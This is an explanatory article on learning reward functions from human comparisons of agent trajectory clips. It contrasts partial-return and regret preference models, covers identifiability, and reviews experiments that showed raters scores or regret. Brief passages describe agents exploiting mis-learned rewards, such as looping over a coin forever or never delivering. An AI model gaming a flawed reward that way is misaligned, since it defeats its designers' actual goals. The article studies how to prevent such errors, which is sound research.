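# Showing raters rewards, regret and outcomes when they compare agent trajectories

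## How people compare trajectory clips, and what a display can add

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by rewarding some of its actions. A reward function sets how much reward each step earns. A programmer can write this function for a simple game, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to, and a common alternative is to learn it from people's judgments. A rater watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and says which is better. After hundreds or thousands of these answers, an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains them, and the agent trains on that function. This method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is better known for tuning chatbots.

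The rater normally sees the two clips and little else. A small body of research examines the effect of also showing other information: the reward that each clip earned, how far it fell short of the best possible play, what the agent hit or picked up on the way, or what happened after the clip ended. This information might help raters express what they want, but it might also just tell them which clip to choose. Distinguishing these effects requires some knowledge of how the learning algorithm interprets a rater's choice.

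### From answers to a reward function

In the standard formal model, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, which leads to a next state and earns a reward *r*. For a delivery van on a grid of streets, the state is the van's position, an action is a move to a neighboring cell, and the reward might be minus one for fuel. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training looks for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. A segment is a short run of states and actions, which the rater sees as a video clip or a path on a map. The algorithm gets the segments and the raters' answers but no rewards, so it has to infer the true reward, meaning the reward function that the answers should reveal.

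Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to modern neural networks. They had in mind tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings. Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted and trained on the current reward estimate, the software sent pairs of clips of that behavior to a rater, and a third process kept refitting the estimate to all the answers so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Raters could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the software discarded the pair. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and averaged three to five seconds per pair. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot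 tasks. With 900 answers, given in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips.

To learn from choices like these, the algorithm needs a preference model: a formula for the chance that a rater prefers one segment to another, given some reward function. Nearly everyone uses a formula of the same shape. It reduces each segment to a single number, *f*, and makes the chance depend on the difference between the two numbers:

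P(A preferred to B) = exp(f(A)) / (exp(f(A)) + exp(f(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(B) − f(A)))

The right-hand version is the logistic function of the gap f(A) − f(B). With no gap, the chance that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The randomness allows for mistakes and close calls. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the predicted choices far more certain without changing which behavior is best, so the scale of the rewards also sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be.

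Fitting the reward is then a search. For each candidate reward function r̂, the algorithm works out how probable the model makes the answers that the raters actually gave, and it grades the candidate by the cross-entropy loss:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ_A × ln P(A preferred to B | r̂) + μ_B × ln P(B preferred to A | r̂) ]

The sum runs over all compared pairs. If the rater chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; for a tie, both are one half. An answer that the model gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gave only 12% adds 2.13. Pure guessing, at 50%, adds 0.69 per answer. Minimizing the loss means finding the rewards that make the raters' answers most probable.

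This search returns a reward function no matter which *f* the programmers choose. If the raters judged by something other than *f*, the search distorts the rewards to fit their choices.

### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

By far the most common choice for *f* is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

*SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from segment comparisons without a reward model, still describes this as the assumption behind most existing work. A more recent example is *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people compare clips of an agent navigating around obstacles and also mark the reasons for their choice. It again sums the predicted rewards of the individual steps and uses the total in the Bradley-Terry formula.

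Partial return includes only the rewards within a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall at high speed and the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, but the crash happens after the first clip ends, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would still say the second clip shows better driving.

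A judgment that looks past the end of the clip needs a way to say how good a situation is. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from *s* onward if it acts as well as possible. A companion quantity, Q*(s, a), is the expected reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally after that. The difference between them is what the action gave up. Adding these losses over the segment gives its regret:

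regret = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ], summed over the steps of the segment

A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best available, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The regret preference model sets *f* to minus the regret, so it predicts that raters are more likely to prefer the segment with less regret.

The formula becomes simpler when each action has a certain result, as it does in most of the experiments on this subject. Then Q*(s, a) is just the reward for the step plus the optimal value of the next state. When the steps add up, each value in the middle of the segment appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends survive:

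regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The bracketed term is the best total still possible after these moves, counted from the start of the segment. Regret is therefore the best total possible at the start minus that term.

Change in expected return uses the same three terms with the signs turned around:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

When outcomes are deterministic, the change in expected return equals the negative of the regret, and the two lead to the same preference model. They differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the regret of buying is 1 whether the ticket wins or not. The change in expected return is 98 for a winning ticket and −2 for a losing one. Regret measures the quality of the decision, while the change in expected return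 also includes luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which they use.

Partial return and regret disagree because behavior is cut into clips. They give identical predictions when actions have deterministic results and two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, since no reward is left to collect afterward and the start values cancel. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which simulates human answers instead of collecting them, compares whole trajectories by summed reward but does not compare shorter segments this way, on the ground that the labels would not match human judgments.

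### A coin, a goal and two segments

A small delivery game illustrates the disagreement. Knox and colleagues designed it for their 2022 study, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used it again for the main experiment on displays in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; April 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*). A van moves one cell at a time on a grid. A move normally earns −1, but a coin on the new cell adds 1, bringing the total to 0. Coins stay in place, so the van can step onto the same one repeatedly. The move that reaches the destination earns 50, without the usual deduction of 1, and ends the episode.

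Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. Its best route has four moves at −1 each and a fifth at +50, so V*(start) is 46. A coin lies in the cell next to the van, on the side away from the destination.

In segment A, the van steps onto the coin cell, goes back, and steps onto it again. The steps earn 0, −1 and 0, for a partial return of −1. The van is now on a cell six moves from the destination. V* for that cell is 45, so the best total the van can still reach is −1 + 45 = 44. The best total from the start was 46, so the regret is 46 − 44 = 2, one point for each of the two steps away from the destination.

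In segment B, the van makes three plain moves toward the destination, for a partial return of −3. It is then two moves away, where V* is 49. The best total is −3 + 49 = 46, the same as at the start, so the regret is 0.

The partial return model gives A an 88% chance of winning the comparison, because A's partial return is higher by 2. The regret model, applied to the same clips and reward function, gives A a 12% chance, because B's regret is lower by 2.

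The choice of model affects what an algorithm learns. Suppose a rater sensibly picks B, and the algorithm assumes partial return. Both segments contain three moves, so the penalties for moving cancel, and the partial returns differ only because A has two coins and B has none. To make the rater's choice likely, the algorithm has to give coins a negative reward, even if the rater only meant that the van should get on with its delivery.

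### How people answer when they see only the clips

Knox and colleagues introduced the regret model and tested it against people's answers. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first taught them the game. The instructions expressed rewards in dollars, and the raters drove the van through practice maps that each introduced one or two rules. Some of these rules are not in the coin example: brick roads cost 2 per move, roadblocks cost an extra 1, and hitting a sheep ends the episode at −50. Since the researchers had chosen the true reward and taught it to the raters, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every segment and see which matched the answers better. Each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, on a single map of ten by ten cells.

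Of 143 people, the researchers removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension survey and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers.

The regret model predicted these answers better than the partial return model. On answers held out from the fitting of the reward scale, its loss was 0.57 per answer, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is real, but both models did only a little better than guessing. A loss of 0.62 means that the model gave a typical answer a chance of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 56%. The researchers also chose many of the pairs because the two models made different predictions about them. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the losses don't measure how well either would do on clips drawn at random.

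Knox and colleagues also tested more directly what the raters took into account. First, they held the difference in partial return constant and found that the change in optimal value from the start of a segment to its end was still correlated with the answers, with rank correlations of 0.3 or more. Second, they fitted a separate weight to each of the three terms in the regret formula. Pure partial return would give a weight of 1 to the rewards within the segment and 0 to both state values, while pure regret would give 1 to the rewards, 1 to the end value and −1 to the start value. The fitted weights, scaled so that the rewards count as 1, were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. Raters therefore gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it had earned, but they adjusted for where it had begun only about half as much as regret requires. This mixed model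 had a loss of 0.55, a little lower than that of pure regret.

Raters in an earlier study by Christiano and colleagues may have had the same habit, since they tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars in the Atari racing game *Enduro*. The researchers also found that short clips of another game, *Qbert*, could be confusing to evaluate, and that longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

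One weakness of regret as a model of human judgment is that it depends on V*, which describes what an optimal agent can achieve in the actual environment, and raters have to guess at that. *SP3O* identifies the regret model's main assumption as the requirement that people comparing segments know, or can estimate, how good each action was. The estimate may be easy in a simple grid. The delivery game was designed to make it harder, since bad behavior is easy to spot but the best move from most positions is difficult to work out.

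Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a rater's wrong guess can mislead the algorithm. In their example, an agent looks for treasure on a grid. A rater who mistakenly believes that the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left re-enters on the right near the treasure, will approve of a move to the left edge. An algorithm that uses the real layout and models the rater as knowing it too can fit this approval only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose using the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of the end state's value, correct or not, and fitting that estimate along with the reward.

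Raters' answers also depend on how capable they believe the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a long detour away from it. The short road is the better choice for an expert driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In the paper's human study, simple priming about the agent's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on people's answers. If a rater expects a clumsy agent, their answers will not follow V*, even though they are not making a mistake.

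### What can go on the screen

Researchers could respond to these findings by looking for a formula that describes raters better, or by keeping the formula and helping raters follow it. Knox and colleagues suggested the second approach at the end of their 2022 paper, where they proposed using the interface to nudge people toward the regret model or another model with good theoretical properties. Knox's slides for the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* list the same idea as future work. One reason to want raters to follow regret was identifiability, which is whether unlimited answers would determine the reward function well enough to give the right behavior.

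Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took up the suggestion. They add that even a preference model that described human judgment perfectly might not be the best basis for an algorithm, because another model might need fewer answers or less computation. They say they aim to change only how people turn their values into a choice, not the values themselves. Their work concerns behavior that unfolds over many steps. When raters compare single chatbot responses, as in most RLHF for language models, the differences between the preference models largely disappear.

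In their experiment on displays, some raters saw the partial return of each segment and others saw its regret. The screens avoided technical terms. They showed partial return as the "score", together with the rewards that made it up. They showed regret as the "opportunity cost", together with the two numbers subtracted to get it, the "best possible score from start" and the "best possible score given your moves". The table applies these displays, and some others a designer might choose, to the pair with the coin.

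| Display | Segment A (onto the coin twice) | Segment B (three moves toward the destination) | Needs a reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 (moves −3, coins +2) | −3 (moves −3) | Yes |
| Regret and its parts | Best possible score from start 46; given your moves 44; opportunity cost 2 | Best possible score from start 46; given your moves 46; opportunity cost 0 | Yes |
| Start and end values | 46 at the start, 45 at the end | 46 at the start, 49 at the end | Yes |
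| Start and end states | Starts five moves from the destination, ends six moves away | Starts five moves from the destination, ends two moves away | No |
| Features | Three moves, two coins | Three moves, no coins | No |
| Outcome | The van needs six more moves to arrive | The van needs two more moves to arrive | No |

A rater who goes by the score will pick A, and one who goes by the opportunity cost will pick B. The state values also favor B. The start values are equal in this pair, so they don't affect the comparison. For segments that begin in different places, displaying the start value would give raters the information that the 2022 raters underweighted.

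The last column of the table shows the difference that matters most in practice. A reward-based display shows a score, a regret, or a value estimate computed from a reward function. In the experiments, the researchers had set the true reward themselves, so they could calculate all of these. Outside the laboratory, raters compare clips to help reveal the true reward, so nobody can compute a display from it in advance. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their display a proof of concept. Regret and value estimates are also harder to compute, because finding V* means working out the best possible behavior in the task. This is quick on a grid of a hundred cells but hard for a complex robot task, where the display could show only an approximation even if the reward function were known.

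A factual display shows what happened or would happen, and needs only a record of the segment or a simulator. The rater still has to judge how much each fact matters. For example, a rater who sees that the van ended six moves from the destination in one clip and two moves away in the other has to decide how much that difference matters compared with two coins, and the algorithm can learn from the decision.

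A display can steer people even when everything on it is true. Segment A looks good if the display lists the coins collected but not the distance to the destination, and pointless if it lists the distance but not the coins. To show outcomes, someone also has to decide how the agent behaves after the clip ends. If the continuation follows the agent's current policy, the display shows a fact about that agent. If it is the best possible continuation, someone has already used a reward function to decide what counts as best.

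## What answers that follow a displayed number can teach

Suppose the software computes a number for each segment from the true reward and displays it, and every rater picks the segment with the better number. The learning algorithm receives only the choices, and how much it can learn from them depends on which number the raters followed.

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues defined identifiability exactly. Their definition assumes an infinite dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, with answers that a preference model generates from the true reward. The preference model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits these answers leads to the same best policies as the true reward, even if the rewards themselves differ. The regret model is identifiable, but the partial return model isn't in some quite ordinary situations.

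### A constant that the answers don't reveal

Suppose the algorithm in the delivery game learns a reward function that is 2 too high at every step, so that a plain move earns 1 instead of −1, a move onto a coin 2 instead of 0, and the delivery 52 instead of 50. Every three-move segment gains 6. Segment A, which goes onto the coin twice, rises from −1 to 5, and segment B, which makes three moves toward the destination, rises from −3 to 3. The gap is still 2, so the partial return model still gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If all segments have the same length, we can't distinguish the two functions from any number of answers.

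The two reward functions call for opposite behavior, though. Under the true reward, a van five moves from the destination should drive straight there, for a total of 46. Under the shifted function, driving straight there earns 4 × 1 + 52 = 56, but driving back and forth for 100 moves first earns 156, so the best policy is to never deliver anything.

Near a coin, a much smaller error is enough. Driving onto the coin and off again earns 0 − 1 = −1. If the algorithm overestimates every step by 0.6, the round trip earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the van can repeat it forever. Underestimating every step makes the agent favor finishing too strongly. If the underestimate is 25 per step, a van with a sheep in the next cell and the destination five moves away scores higher by hitting the sheep (−75) than by delivering (4 × (−26) + 25 = −79).

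The constant does no harm if all episodes are the same length, because every policy then gains or loses the same amount. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), which studies episodes of fixed length, notes that answers depend on the reward only through differences between trajectories. It therefore states its guarantees in terms of predicted choices, not recovered rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that the constant-shift problem partly explains why researchers so often make all episodes the same length.

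Another remedy is to include pairs in which one segment ends early. Adding 2 to every step adds 2 to a segment of one move but 6 to a segment of three, so the gap changes. Suppose a rater compares a one-move delivery worth 50 with three plain moves worth −3 in total. A shift of 30 would make these 80 and 87 and reverse the predicted choice, so a rater who picks the delivery rules out that shift. A shift of 2 only narrows the gap from 53 to 49, and the choice is practically certain under the model either way, so this pair limits the constant but doesn't determine it.

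Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately collected pairs like this for their display experiment. In a later experiment, where they trained raters to follow a preference model instead of showing them numbers, they mostly generated segments by choosing random actions. The raters trained on partial return followed it more closely, but the algorithm that assumes partial return often learned poor reward functions from their answers. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which only one segment reached the destination early, the same algorithm found near-optimal behavior more often at every dataset size they tried. Much of the trouble therefore came from the choice of segments, since the raters had answered as the algorithm assumed.

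### What error-free answers leave out

Partial return has another weakness, which appears when raters follow it without mistakes. Knox and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can take a safe action that earns 0, or a risky one that has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. But a rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing with either prize, so it's impossible to tell from the answers whether the agent should gamble.

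With infinite data, raters' occasional mistakes would reveal the size of the prize. Under the logistic formula, a rater who compares winning with the safe result chooses wrongly about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9, a difference that no real study could measure.

The problem arises even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can finish with one move that has a reward of −10, or with two moves that have a reward of −4 each. If each clip shows one move, a rater who follows partial return prefers either of the −4 moves to the −10 move. The rater would give the same answers if the two moves had rewards of −6 each, although the longer route would then total −12 and the single move would be better.

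*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If raters make mistakes exactly as the logistic formula predicts, unlimited comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the segments, which at best determines the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments determines much less. The first result is consistent with the constant-shift problem because it allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty segment. It also depends heavily on the mistakes following the logistic formula exactly.

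Showing raters the partial return is meant to make them consistent, but the partial return model learns the sizes of rewards from how often raters choose the trajectory with the lower score. If a rater always picks the higher score, the algorithm learns the order of the scores but not how far apart they are.

### Why regret is identifiable

Regret avoids these problems because it can't fall below zero, the value for a segment without mistakes. The proof by Knox and colleagues uses this fact. With unlimited answers, the algorithm can rank all segments from least to most regret. The segments tied for least regret are exactly those without mistakes. Together they show the best actions in each state, which define the best policies. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the same segments first, so it must have the same best policies.

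The proof depends only on the order of the segments, so it works for error-free answers as well as noisy ones. In the gamble with a prize of 11, the risky action has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, these values swap, so the answers reverse. The constant shift also becomes detectable. If every step earned 2 more, the van would do best to stay near the coin, and the regret model would predict that raters prefer segment A. Raters who prefer B therefore provide evidence against the shift.

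The theorem assumes that raters give unlimited answers and see every possible pair, and it doesn't establish how many answers an algorithm needs in practice. It also assumes that the answers follow regret. Without a display, raters must recognize good decisions themselves to answer this way, but they don't have to if they are shown the exact regret.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms assume that raters' preferences are based on partial return, so they may treat answers from raters who see regret as if those answers were based on partial return too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the algorithm learns in that case.

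The optimal advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the negative of one step's regret. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. A segment's negative regret is the sum of its steps' advantages. The partial return model also adds up one number per step and puts the total into the same logistic formula. So if raters follow regret, the advantages best explain their answers, and the algorithm treats them as rewards. The table shows the result for moves in the delivery game.

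| Move | True reward | V* before and after | Advantage, learned as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the coin, away from the destination | 0 | 46, then 45 | 0 + 45 − 46 = −1 |
| Off the coin, toward the destination | −1 | 45, then 46 | −1 + 46 − 45 = 0 |
| Plain move toward the destination | −1 | 46, then 47 | −1 + 47 − 46 = 0 |
| Delivery | 50 | 50, then 0 | 50 + 0 − 50 = 0 |

The last column badly misdescribes what matters in the game. It gives the delivery no value and makes picking up this coin look like a penalty. An agent that trains on these numbers still behaves correctly, because the most it can earn from any state is 0, and it earns 0 only by taking the best action every time. The 2023 paper proves that the best policies stay the same, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites this equivalence before choosing a method that learns a policy directly from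 the answers.

In simulations on 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm even learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, because each estimate immediately indicates whether a move was good. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why algorithms that assume people judge by partial return have worked so well, even though people don't seem to.

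With a finite number of answers, the estimates contain errors, and the constant shift returns. The best action in a state should score exactly 0, but nothing in an algorithm that assumes partial return makes it do so. If the scores are too high, the agent may find a loop that earns a positive total and repeat it forever. If they are too low, it may rush to end the episode. The researchers compared treating the estimates as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that a constant shift can't affect. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

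A partial fix is to treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and earns 0, and to include steps from that state in the segments. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0, but not to 0. A computer that followed the regret model gave all the answers in these experiments, so the results show what happens when answers conform perfectly to that model.

Advantages also depend on the environment in which the algorithm learned them. Suppose a barrier closes the road to the destination, and a van that drives into it stays where it is. The true reward subtracts 1 for each attempt, so the van should look for a detour. But the learned advantage of moving toward the destination from that cell is still 0, so the van can keep driving into the barrier forever without penalty.

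The opposite mismatch, in which raters follow partial return and the algorithm treats their answers as based on regret, can do more damage. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, staying in a good state gives a reward slightly below zero. Moving gives zero but leads to a bad state, where every step gives −1. A rater who sees one-step clips and goes by partial return prefers moving. An algorithm that treats this preference as based on regret learns that moving is the better decision and sends the agent to the bad state. But if raters follow regret and understand the environment correctly, all three learning models that Marklund and Van Roy consider recover a reward function that fits the raters' goals. Their analysis covers tasks that never end, where a constant shift is harmless.

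On these theoretical grounds, regret is the better number for raters to follow, provided that someone can compute it.

### The display needs the reward that it should help to find

Computing a score or regret requires a reward function, and computing an exact regret also requires the best policy under it. A designer could avoid searching for the best policy by using the values of the agent's current policy. Under the preference model in *SP3O*, raters similarly need to understand only where the policy under evaluation would lead. But these values are still sums of rewards, and a designer who already had the true reward could train the agent on it directly, without raters.

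Outside an experiment, the designer would have to compute the display from a guess at the reward function. If raters just pick the trajectory with the higher score, their answers depend only on that guess. A rater who strongly wants the van to avoid flooded streets would then give the same answers as one who doesn't mind them at all, and no algorithm could tell the two apart from those answers. At best, it could recover the reward function the designer guessed.

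Raters would probably not copy everything. A simple model, offered as an illustration and not taken from any study, shows what happens if they copy in part. Suppose a rater judges each segment by a weighted average of two partial returns. The one on the screen gets a weight of *w*, and the one based on the rater's own values gets 1 − *w*. Both are sums over the same steps, so the average is a sum over those steps as well. An algorithm that assumes partial return then finds, apart from any constant shift:

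learned reward = *w* × displayed reward + (1 − *w*) × rater's own reward

Suppose the rater scores a flooded street at −4, but the display scores it at 0 because the designer forgot about floods. If *w* is 0.75, the algorithm learns a score of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Suppose also that driving through the flood saves two moves, each scored at −1. The rater would want the van to go around, since the flood loses 4 points and the shortcut saves only 2. Under the learned score, the flood loses only 1 point, so the agent drives through.

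The designer can't detect the error from the answers. A rater who scores the flood at −2 and gives the display half the weight would give the same answers, as would one who scores it at −1 and ignores the display. More answers don't help, because the partial return model fits all three cases equally well. The designer could work backward to −4 if they knew *w*, but they can't estimate *w* from answers collected with a single fixed display. The error is largest where the designer's guess is furthest from the raters' values, which is where the designer most needs their answers.

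A regret display has the same problem. At the turn before the flood, the display gives the shortcut an advantage of 0 and the detour −2, while the rater's own values give the shortcut −2 and the detour 0. With *w* at 0.75, the weighted averages are −0.5 for the shortcut and −1.5 for the detour, so the agent again drives through the flood. Identifiability doesn't prevent this, because the theorem only guarantees that answers reveal the best policies under the reward that produced them, which here is partly the designer's.

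### What a display with a known reward can test

The best reply to this argument is that the display was only a proof of concept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to measure how far raters can be moved toward a preference model when they have all the information they need to follow it. If raters had ignored an exact number on the screen, there would be little reason to expect much from a reworded question or a short training session. Those two methods don't require the true reward while raters are comparing segments. The learning algorithm received only the raters' answers, not the true reward.

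The reply succeeds for that purpose, because researchers can't test how well answers follow a preference model without knowing the reward behind them. The circularity matters when someone uses the results to argue that a display would help discover values nobody has written down.

The experiment can't support that argument, because the raters learned the same reward function that the software used for the display. The two rewards in the weighted average are therefore equal. If both the rater and the display score a hazard at −4, the algorithm learns *w* × (−4) + (1 − *w*) × (−4) = −4, whatever *w* is. It learns the same reward function whether raters think carefully about each segment or only look for the higher number. A more accurate learned reward could mean that the display helped raters express what they had been taught, or that they reproduced the researchers' reward function by following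 the displayed numbers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider whether the displays simply taught raters the reward function better. They had already excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test. They argue that a display that only improved raters' understanding should have made their answers fit both preference models better. Instead, the answers fitted each model best when raters had seen that model's number. The researchers accept that better knowledge of the reward might explain some of the effect, but they expect this part to be small.

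This is good evidence that the displays did more than teach the rules. It doesn't show whether raters were still using their own judgment, because copying the score would also make their answers match partial return best, and copying the regret would make them match regret best. To separate copying from judgment, the display has to disagree with what the raters believe. Researchers could teach people that a hazard carries a penalty of 4, show them scores that leave it out, and see what penalty the algorithm learns. A penalty near 4 would mean that the raters had kept to their own values, and one near 0 would mean that they had adopted the display's.

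## The experiment that showed raters returns or regret

In the main experiment on displays, the numbers on the screen always matched the reward function that raters had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to know how closely people would follow an exact number if nobody told them to use it. They called it the Privileged experiment because its screens rely on information that the software wouldn't normally have.

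### Three groups and three screens

The researchers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and reused the rules, lessons and map of the 2022 delivery study. Participants had to live in the United States, have completed at least 100 other tasks on the site, and have an approval rating of at least 99%. They earned $5, which was meant to come to about $15 an hour for a typical person. Because of an error, they never saw the consent form the ethics board had approved. The researchers reported this to the board, which later allowed them to use the data.

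While learning the game on the practice maps, all three groups of raters saw four numbers: the score, the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given their moves, and the opportunity cost. The instructions explained opportunity cost as the least money the driver had lost by taking this route instead of the best one. So the control group also learned what partial return and regret were, under other names. The groups differed only in what they saw afterward, when they compared segments.

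In the first round of data collection, 39 raters saw each segment's score and the rewards that made it up. Another 43 saw each segment's opportunity cost (its regret) and the two "best possible" scores used to calculate it. The 42 raters in the control group saw only the two paths. A second round added pairs in which one segment ends early, and the proportion of these pairs differed between groups. Over both rounds, 64 raters saw the score and gave 2,532 answers, 65 saw the regret and gave 2,531, and 50 saw neither and gave 1,793 (Hatgis-Kessell et al., January 2025 version).

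Each rater judged 35 to 50 pairs by answering "Which shows better behavior?" Raters could choose the left path, the right path, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The instructions didn't tell raters to base their choice on the numbers.

In the first round, every segment had three moves, and the two segments in a pair started in different places. Suppose that in segment C, the van starts ten moves from the destination and makes three plain moves toward it. In segment D, it starts four moves away, makes one move in the wrong direction and then two in the right one. The three groups would see the following:

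| Group | Segment C | Segment D |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | −3 |
| Regret | Best from start 41; given your moves 41; opportunity cost 0 | Best from start 47; given your moves 45; opportunity cost 2 |
| Control | Path only | Path only |

In principle, a rater in the control group could work out all of these numbers. The scores take a little addition, but the other numbers require finding the best route from each position.

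### Two measures of conformity

The first measure of conformity is the cross-entropy loss, calculated with the true reward instead of a learned one. A lower loss means the preference model predicts the raters' preferences better.

The researchers still had to choose the scale of the rewards. Suppose the scores in every pair differ by 2, and raters pick the higher score three times out of four. At the original scale, the partial return model predicts that they will pick it 88% of the time, and its loss is 0.63 per answer. If we shrink all the rewards to 55% of their original size, the model predicts 75%, and the loss falls to 0.56. Without this adjustment, a model could do badly just because raters were less consistent than the size of the rewards implied. The researchers tried a fixed list of scales and compared the groups at the scale with the lowest loss.

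The second measure, noiseless accuracy, is the share of answers that match a model which always picks the segment with the better number. It doesn't use the logistic formula, which makes it easier to interpret, but it treats a gap of 1 the same as a gap of 50, whereas the loss penalizes a wrong prediction much more across a wide gap than across a narrow one.

### How far the numbers moved the answers

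Both displays brought raters much closer to the model behind them, as the accuracies show:

| Preference model | Control group | Group that saw this model's number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | 26.7 points |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 19.9 points |

The losses changed in the same direction. To compare them, the researchers ranked the answers of two groups by the probability the model assigned them and tested whether one group tended to rank higher. For the accuracies, they compared the numbers of matching and non-matching answers. All four comparisons gave p < 0.01, so differences this large would be very unlikely if the displays had no effect and the answers were independent.

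The two groups ended up at almost the same accuracy, but showing the score shifted raters' choices more, since the control group was already closer to regret. Partial return predicted that group's choices slightly less accurately than chance, partly because the researchers, as in 2022, chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. On such pairs, people who lean toward regret will often choose against the higher score, even if they would follow it on most pairs drawn at random.

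The displays also changed how much weight raters gave to the van's position. The researchers plotted the answers against the difference in the segments' partial returns and the difference in how much each segment improved the van's position, measured by optimal value. In the control and regret groups, raters favored the segment that improved the position more, even among pairs with the same difference in partial return. This influenced raters in the score group much less, although they could still see where each van ended up and had learned about opportunity cost in their lessons. The researchers judged this from the plots, without a statistical test, but it fits the accuracies.

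### The answers that went against the number

About a quarter of the answers in each group still didn't match the number on the screen. Some of these may not be real disagreements, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain how they scored ties when calculating accuracy.

Ties come up easily in this game. Segments C and D both score −3, so a model that predicts the higher-scoring segment can't choose between them, and a rater who answers "same" has followed the display perfectly. If the calculation counts this answer as a miss, it understates how closely raters followed the score. For example, if a tenth of all answers were ties and all of them counted as misses, the accuracy on the remaining answers would be 84%, not 75%. If the calculation counts "same" as a match, part of the display's measured effect comes from simply showing raters that two scores are equal, which people in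 the control group would have to work out by adding. The definition in Knox and colleagues' 2022 proofs gives each segment an even chance when the scores are equal, but it doesn't specify how to grade a "same" answer.

The loss doesn't have this ambiguity, because when the two numbers are equal, the model gives each segment a probability of 50% and either answer adds 0.69 to the loss. The losses and the accuracies show an effect in the same direction, so the way the researchers scored ties probably affects how large the effect is more than whether there is one.

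Raters could also follow the wrong number on the regret screen. Segment C has an opportunity cost of 0 and segment D has one of 2, so C is better under the regret model. But D has the higher best possible score given the van's moves, 45 to C's 41, because it starts much closer to the destination. A rater who compares these scores would disagree with the regret model while still using the display. This mistake is plausible. Knox and colleagues considered a model in which people ignore the value of the starting position, which amounts to comparing the best possible scores given the moves.

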